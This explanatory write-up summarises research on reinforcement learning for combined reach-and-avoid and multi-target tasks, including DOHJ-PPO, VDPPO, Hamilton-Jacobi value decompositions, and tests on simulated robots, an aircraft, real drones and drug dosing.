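PPO also needs policies that choose actions at random, so the reach-avoid equation has to average over actions, as in RC-PPO. Sharpless and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic system, no random policy can exceed the optimal discounted value under this equation, and that some policy attains that value. Maximising the averaged value is therefore still the right aim.

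### Tests on simulated robots and an aircraft

In the first test, the agent drifts upwards through a small grid and can steer left or right. A wide obstacle lies just above the target, so an agent that enters the target in the wrong place can't get around it. Agents trained on the new value reached the target and stayed in safe regions afterwards. In a second grid with two targets, reach-reach agents visited both, while agents trained on the ordinary reach value stopped after one.

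The main experiments used four simulated systems, each with a reach-always-avoid and a reach-reach task:

| System | Reach and always avoid | Reach both targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Bring its head to a point beyond a low ceiling without falling | Hop to a point ahead and one behind |
| F16 aircraft | Fly through a slice of airspace, then avoid the wall behind it | Fly through a high and a low cylinder |
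| SafetyGym, a simple vehicle | Reach the centre among eight obstacles and stay inside the walls | Drive to two opposite corners |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot | Jump one obstacle to the target, then avoid another | Run to a point far ahead and one far behind |

Sharpless and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods. Four were constrained methods such as Lagrangian PPO, three were reachability methods including RC-PPO, and three came from temporal logic and multi-objective learning. The researchers ran each trained agent 1,000 times from new random starting conditions.

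DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate on all eight tasks. The paper shows the rates only as bars, so the exact differences aren't available. Almost every method often achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both. DOHJ-PPO's lead was larger on the harder systems, especially HalfCheetah. It was the only method that did well on both kinds of task, and it generally needed the fewest steps to succeed.

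Part of this lead is expected, since none of the other methods was designed for these objectives. One of the temporal-logic baselines for reach-reach learned to reach each target separately and headed first for the one with the lower value. The results for constrained PPO, the main baseline, also depended heavily on how the task was written. Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions for reach-reach. The one closest to the true objective used the smaller of the two best margins and did worst by far. Another added the two margins and did much better, although a large margin in one target can then make up for missing the other.

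The DOHJ-PPO paper says that the method needs little or no tuning. It has no weight to balance the target against the hazard, which is an advantage over Lagrangian methods. But the learning rate, discount schedule and scale of the margins still differed between systems.

All these results come from the group that proposed the method. The code wasn't public when the paper appeared, because it came from another group whose permission was still pending. The appendix prints the target margins as positive outside the targets, so anyone who rebuilds the experiments from it will have to reverse their sign.

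### Random disturbances

The two theorems cover deterministic systems only, because averages can't trade places with maxima and minima. DOHJ-PPO exchanges them anyway, as an approximation.

For example, suppose the agent has reached the target with a safety margin of 3. Even under the safest policy, it crashes in the next step with probability 0.1, which gives a margin of −1, and otherwise keeps its margin of 3. The averaged avoid value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. The modified margin is therefore positive, and the value indicates success even though one run in ten ends in a crash.

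To see how much this matters in practice, Sharpless and colleagues added random noise to the velocities of HalfCheetah, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. They compared DOHJ-PPO with the three best other methods on each task. On the reach-always-avoid task, its best success rate was 8% to 22% above the next method's up to the moderate noise level, but at the highest level all methods did equally badly. On the reach-reach task, its lead was over 30% at every noise level except the moderate one, where it was over 15%.

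DOHJ-PPO therefore kept its lead despite the approximation. This is weaker evidence for safety, because the test compared success rates and didn't check whether a positive value still meant success. Each curve also shows the maximum over only three training runs, so the results don't indicate how much the runs varied.

### Longer tasks and VDPPO

The project page for *Dual-Objective RL with Novel HJB Forms* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the two theorems as base cases of a more general algebra. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) develops this algebra for a broad class of temporal-logic formulas.

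If the agent has to satisfy φ or ψ, it can choose whichever is worth more, so the value of "φ or ψ" is the larger of the two values. As the boat example showed, the value of "φ and ψ" can't in general be computed from the two separate values. It can be when one of the two parts doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, such as "the agent is in target 1 now". The method therefore rewrites a formula until every "and" it has to split is of this kind.

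An agent may have to reach N targets in any order and never enter a hazard. It must reach one of the targets at a moment when it can still complete the rest of the task. The modified margin for target i is the smaller of rᵢ and the value of the task without target i, and the agent uses the largest of these margins. The same step applies to each remaining task with N − 1 targets, and so on until the only task left is to avoid the hazard.

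This avoids a problem described in an earlier section, where some temporal-logic agents solved one subgoal at a time and reached states from which they could not achieve the next. Here, the value of reaching a subgoal includes what the agent can do afterwards.

The drawback is the number of value functions, because the method needs one for each set of targets the agent may still have to visit:

| Task | Value functions |
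|---|---|
| Reach a target, always avoid a hazard | 2 |
| Reach two targets in either order | 3 |
| Reach N targets in any order, always avoid a hazard | 2ᴺ |
| Reach N targets in a fixed order, always avoid a hazard | N + 1 |
| Return to each of N targets forever, always avoid a hazard | N |

When the targets can be reached in any order, the number grows exponentially, as it does for automata. Sharpless and colleagues consider this growth fundamental. They suggest ignoring some orders as an approximation but leave this to future work.

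The last task in the table never ends, so it needs a new equation. Reaching target 1 counts only if the agent can go on to target 2, and reaching the last target counts only if it can go on to target 1 again. The values therefore depend on one another in a loop, so none can be calculated before the others. The paper gives a discounted update for all N values together and proves that it is a contraction whose solution approaches the correct value as γ approaches 1. Discounting also makes the agent prefer shorter loops.

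The training algorithm, VDPPO, uses one network for all the value functions and one for all the policies. Each network receives a label for the current subtask as an extra input. When the agent completes a subtask, it switches to the label of the next one.

Sharpless and colleagues compared VDPPO in simulation with four other methods, including one that uses an automaton. They trained each learning method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting conditions. In a simple environment with several targets and buildings to avoid, every method got worse as the number of targets that could be reached in any order grew, but VDPPO remained the best. When the order was fixed, it reliably completed tasks with up to 128 targets. It also had the highest success rate on three harder tasks. In the largest of these, which had a 39-dimensional state, a robot arm had to handle a cube and a drawer.

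They also tested it on real robots. In one task, a small drone and a four-legged robot had to herd three other drones through a narrow gap to a target. The herded drones moved away from whatever was nearest. The herding drone flew through the gap to collect them, while the slower four-legged robot waited on the other side, moved out of their way and then stopped them from spreading out. In the other task, two drones repeatedly delivered packages to changing locations and returned to the four-legged robot for supplies. Obstacles kept the robot in a central area where the drones weren't allowed to fly, so it moved to the edge of that area to meet them. The robots completed the deliveries without crashing. The main text gives no success rate for these runs.

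The experiments mostly used margins with only two values, one inside the target or hazard and one outside. Sharpless and colleagues found that graded margins can lead to odd behaviour, such as reaching the target and then moving far away to widen the safety margin. Two-valued margins remove this incentive, but they also give the agent no reason to keep a safe distance from the hazard rather than narrowly miss it.

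### Worst-case disturbances and drug dosing

In *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, Hirsch and colleagues prove that both theorems still hold in continuous time with a fixed final time and an opponent who controls the disturbances. Other decompositions fail in that setting, so the result isn't obvious.

Without an opponent, an agent can solve reach-reach by comparing two plans, one that visits target 1 first and one that visits target 2 first. With an opponent, this comparison can fail. Suppose the opponent is the wind, and only the wind moves the vehicle. If the wind blows one way, the vehicle passes through target 1 and then target 2, and if it blows the other way, the order is reversed. The wind can prevent either order, but the vehicle always visits both targets. The values of both fixed-order tasks therefore indicate failure, although reach-reach is certain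 to succeed. The modified margin r̃ gives the right answer because it doesn't fix the order in advance.

Hirsch and colleagues applied both results to simulated drug treatments. In the kidney example from the first section, the disturbance could change the rates at which the drug moved through the body by up to half. A controller based on the reach-avoid value raised the concentration in the blood quickly, and the drug later reached a toxic level in the kidneys, even when they stopped the infusion as soon as total exposure was sufficient. The reach-always-avoid controller achieved the same exposure without toxicity.

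Their second example was a reach-reach task in a cell with two proteins that bind to each other and become inactive. Each protein's concentration had to exceed a threshold at some time. A controller that tried to raise both at once failed, while the reach-reach controller timed their production so that each passed its threshold.

Both simulations assume that a doctor can adjust the dose continuously, so a real treatment plan would need converting into separate doses. The controllers switch between policies when one value overtakes another. Hirsch and colleagues warn that switching could go wrong if the values are inaccurate, as they often are in reinforcement learning.

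### A single task that covers the standard ones

These decompositions build on several basic reachability problems. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch and colleagues combine the five standard ones into the generalised reach-avoid task. The system succeeds by reaching a target before the final time or by being in a certain set of states at the final time, and it has to stay out of a hazard until it succeeds. Removing the target, the hazard or that final set of states, or choosing the margins suitably, gives each of the five standard tasks.

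Solving the two options separately isn't enough when there is an opponent. In the paper's example, a point on a line starts at −2. The agent can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the final set is everything below 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the target by pushing left, but the point then finishes below 1. It can make the point finish above 1 by pushing right, but the point then has to cross the target. The agent therefore always succeeds, even though the disturbance can defeat either option alone.

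The designer can also use the final set to join tasks at a known time, by solving the later task first and using its value at the changeover as the margin of the final set in the earlier task. This works for tasks with fixed times and for systems whose dynamics change at a known moment, such as a drug treatment with separate phases. All these tasks use the same differential equation, with different conditions at the final time. Reach-always-avoid still takes two calculations, one for the avoid value and one for the modified target, but both can use this equation.
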